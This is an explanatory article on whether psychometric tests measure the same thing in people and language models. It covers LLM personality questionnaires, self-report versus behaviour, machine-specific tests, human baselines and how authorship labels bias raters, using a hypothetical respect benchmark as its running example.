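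The organisers can detect this from how the two answers vary together, but not from the totals. If the trait has a variance of 1 in both groups and the errors are independent, the covariance between the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for people and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for chatbots. A real study would need at least three questions, because two are too few to estimate separate loadings.

Different intercepts cause a simpler problem. If developers train every chatbot to open with a polite phrase, the chatbots' intercept for courtesy might rise from 3 to 3.6. Comparisons between chatbots would still be fair, but each chatbot would score 0.6 points higher on courtesy than an equally respectful person.

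### Personality questionnaires

Most of the evidence about invariance between people and language models comes from questionnaires that models fill in about themselves. These studies don't test crowd ratings, since nobody judges how the models treat users. They are still useful here because they show how a test can produce plausible scores without measuring the same thing in both groups.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people. These questionnaires include opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". To score a reversed statement on a five-point scale, researchers subtract the answer from 6. Someone who answers 4 to both statements gets a 4 and a 2, which average 3.

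A model that answers 4 to everything will therefore score at the midpoint of the scale on any trait with as many reversed statements as ordinary ones. In one human sample that the 2026 position paper cites, average trait scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A researcher who compared only averages might conclude that the model has a typical human personality.

The 2023 study measured this tendency to agree by subtracting the average score on reversed statements from the average on ordinary ones. A respondent who always answers 4 gets a difference of 2. People's differences average close to 0. GPT-4 got 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and the other two models got about 1.5.

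The researchers then had the models answer a 60-item questionnaire while imitating 100 invented people. When real people answer it, the items fall into five groups, one for each "Big Five" personality trait. None of the models produced this pattern, yet some of their answers looked very reliable. Llama 2's answers scored 0.94 on Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability that is high when answers to a trait's items rise and fall together. The same answers scored only 0.49 on an index of how well a single trait explained them, where 0.95 is acceptable.

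Human answers reached only 0.79 on the same index, so the questionnaire's theory is imperfect for people too. When the researchers divided each trait into three parts, the fit improved to 0.90 for people but got worse for most models.

In the position paper's example, the statement about being inventive had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 repetitions by GPT-4. Squaring these loadings gives the share of variance the trait explained, which was 36% in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the human figure reflects differences between people, while GPT-4's reflects chance variation within one model. One person answering 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those out.

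Newer models can differ from one another in the same way. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four models that imitated people from demographic descriptions. For each pair of models, 16 to 22 of the 44 personality items had significantly different loadings. Comparisons between models therefore need a test of invariance too.

### Self-description and behaviour

If a questionnaire measures a trait, its scores should also predict behaviour. In October 2025, Jung, Lutz and colleagues tested this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models* by giving 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They recruited 150 people for comparison and excluded six who failed attention checks.

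Reliability was moderate. When the researchers reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as people did. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

The scores also correlated with one another as psychologists would expect from research on people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (0.47). Models whose answers gave more weight to authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism (0.43), the belief that women are pure and need men's protection, and those whose answers gave more weight to fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). But with only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0 to 0.78.

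Jung and colleagues then had the models write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise people facing moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour in these tasks, and the correlations for sexism and racism were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the letters with the most gender-stereotyped wording.

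The behavioural measures are also flawed. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so letters about women score higher partly for grammatical reasons. In the housing task, a small model with little information about a city may recommend neighbourhoods almost at random and appear unbiased. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, showed almost no gap between Black and white users, while much larger models showed wide gaps. Better measures might weaken the negative correlations, but the study gives no reason to think that a model's answers about prejudice predict its behaviour.

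One possible explanation is that the questionnaires use human concepts that don't suit machines. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five groups, which had Cronbach's alpha values of at least 0.93 and reappeared when Contreras split the data in half.

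Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. Three model raters judged all of them, and 151 people judged a sample of 300. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Property | Self-report and people's ratings | Model raters' and people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
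| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Errors in people's ratings can't explain the low average for self-report, because those ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. People and model raters largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' own answers correlated slightly negatively with those ratings. The figures for single properties are uncertain because there were so few models. The interval for verbosity, for example, runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

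Writing items for machines therefore did not make self-report a good guide to behaviour. The organisers of the respect benchmark should have people rate the chatbots' replies rather than ask the chatbots whether they are respectful. They should also be careful about using model raters to validate a questionnaire. On responsiveness, self-report correlated with the model raters' judgements at 0.53, so a study without human raters would have found the questionnaire fairly valid. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just statistically significant, in a single test.

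### The case for tests built for machines

In a 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving AI systems tests designed for people. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse, so the number doesn't mean what it would for a person.

Psychologists choose and score a test's questions using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and an AI system does not belong to that population. The trait may also fail to transfer to AI systems, because theories of personality describe how people think, feel and behave. A test will produce a score whether or not an AI system has the trait, so the score cannot show that the trait exists. Researchers still have to decide what population of AI systems a test should describe.

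Sühr and colleagues call for tests of how AI systems actually differ, based on theories that an experiment could prove wrong. Such theories might not include a trait such as anxiety, and some useful properties might have no human equivalent. Machines also allow better experiments. For the respect benchmark, the organisers could send the same loan question once politely and once with an insult, measure how much the reply changes, and repeat this thousands of times.

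*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes replacing a single score with a profile of each system, covering properties such as how well its confidence matches its accuracy, how easily users can sway it, and whether its behaviour drifts over time. This suits buyers, because an accurate system that gives in to every confident user may be a poor choice for a bank. The proposal comes from two people at an AI company, and researchers would still need to show that each part of the profile predicts behaviour.

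Tests built only for machines can't be used to compare machines with people. A company deciding whether to replace its customer-service staff with a chatbot needs to measure both on the same scale.

### When comparison with people is useful

The company can make this comparison without assuming that a chatbot has human traits. It could send the same customer messages to its staff and the chatbot, shuffle the replies and have customers rate them. The result would be a claim about task performance. Sühr and colleagues accept that we can learn something from such comparisons about what AI systems can do, and that benchmarks are useful for ranking systems. In the 2023 paper, they also allow that human tests could be informative if researchers first show that models behave like people.

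A comparison depends on which people take part. Suppose trained debt advisers average 4.3 for respect, randomly chosen adults average 3.4, and the chatbot averages 3.9. The chatbot is below "human level" by one standard and above it by the other. The organisers should therefore name the comparison group, give everyone the same prompts and time, and report the spread of the human scores. Knowing that a quarter of the advisers score below 3.9, for example, is more informative than knowing only their average.

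In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) agree that the usual human baselines are poor. Many come from small, easily recruited groups, or from people who answered different questions from the AI system. The researchers propose improving the human scale instead of abandoning it, by measuring each ability in levels based on how many people in the world could do a task. If each level is set so that a tenth as many people can do its tasks as those of the level below, one person in 1,000 can do a task at level 3.

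No test has a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate the world's success rate from that of a smaller group. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. The typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning tests, but 12 to 16 points on international school tests in maths and science. On the school tests, the predictions also ranked the questions less accurately than the subgroups' unadjusted results did. The predictions had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted results.

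The levels were also uneven. For knowledge, each level was about 5 times as demanding as the one below, so level 3 would mean one person in about 130. For attention, the factor was about 17, so level 3 would mean one person in about 4,900. Recalibration can reveal such differences, but the method needs better human data before anyone can treat its levels as facts about the world's population. It also covers abilities, where a task has a right answer, so it would be harder to use for measuring respect.

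### Testing for invariance

Researchers can test whether invariance holds. They often look for differential item functioning, where equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of getting a question right. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) looked for it in translated AI benchmarks. On a set of school maths problems in ten languages, an average of 48.3% of the questions tested worked differently from the English versions. On a general knowledge test, the figure was 31.8%, and for Swahili it was 69%. Across both tests, the average change in difficulty shifted a model's chance of success by about 22 percentage points.

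Those groups are languages, but the organisers of the respect benchmark could compare human and chatbot authors in a similar way. They could take all the replies that earned the points for not insulting the user, considering the user's situation and leaving the decision to the user. If 80% of the human replies in this set also earned the point for not talking down to the user, compared with 60% of the chatbot replies, the question about talking down works differently for the two groups.

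The organisers could then leave that question out of comparisons with people and report it separately. But this test assumes the other three questions are comparable. If raters are harsher on chatbots across all four, every question will look fair.

### Who raters think wrote the reply

Raters may be harsher on chatbots, possibly for reasons unrelated to the text. If they give the same reply a 4 when they believe a person wrote it and a 3 when they believe a chatbot did, invariance fails. To measure this effect, researchers need to show people identical texts with randomly assigned authorship labels. As *Know Your Author* (2026) points out, comparing real human and AI texts mixes the effect of the label with differences in the writing.

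In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 language models which of two short passages better matched a given literary style. The pairs covered 30 styles, and each had one passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and one by GPT-4. The passages were shown with no authorship labels, correct labels or reversed labels.

| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models' choices of GPT-4's passage |
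|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's passage by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 among models. Some of the effect could come from Queneau's name, which the labels included. The models still favoured the passage labelled human when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but Haverals and Martin did not repeat that check with people. An organiser who uses model raters should therefore be especially careful to hide who wrote each reply.

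The effect also appears in emotional support, which is closer to respect. Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to emotional situations they had described. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) reports that people found the replies more empathic and supportive when the replies were labelled as human-written.

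*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, describes 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people. Participants rated a text 6.2% lower on average when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped with it.

A label can also change what people think a reply means. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people interpreted replies that did not fit the conversation. They saw irony significantly less often when they believed the replies came from an AI (634 times) than when they believed they came from a person (842 times). They also classified the replies as polite less often when they believed an AI wrote them (40 times against 102), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

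Other studies find little or no effect. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an AI model, a human expert or no one. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries, found that people did not distrust AI-written research blogs when they knew AI had written them. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a review of studies about news, found no consistent loss of credibility.

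The property being rated may explain much of the disagreement. Readers can judge an argument or a news report without asking whether its author cares about them, but empathy is partly about the author's attitude. Respect is too, so telling raters who wrote a reply may well affect how respectful they find it. The organisers can test this by collecting replies from people and from the chatbot, and randomly telling raters that either a person or a chatbot wrote them. The averages below are invented.

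| Actual author | Raters believe a person wrote it | Raters believe a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot | 4.1 | 3.7 |

People score 0.3 points higher than the chatbot when both are labeled correctly, but 0.1 points lower when both have the same label. The labels therefore change the gap by 0.4 points.

A company comparing its chatbot's replies with human ones should label them correctly if it wants to know how customers will react to a chatbot they know is a chatbot, and give both the same label if it wants to know which replies are better written. Neither comparison shows whether the chatbot is respectful in the way a person is. Arena's voters know that both replies come from AI systems, so a penalty for being AI that applies equally to all the systems won't affect the ranking.

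Removing the labels does not fully solve the problem, because raters will guess who wrote each reply. Rubin and colleagues found that people gave supposedly human replies lower ratings when they suspected that an AI had helped. The suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or a cold reply may have made people suspect an AI. The organisers should therefore ask raters for their guesses, but only after they have finished rating, so that the question doesn't draw attention to authorship.
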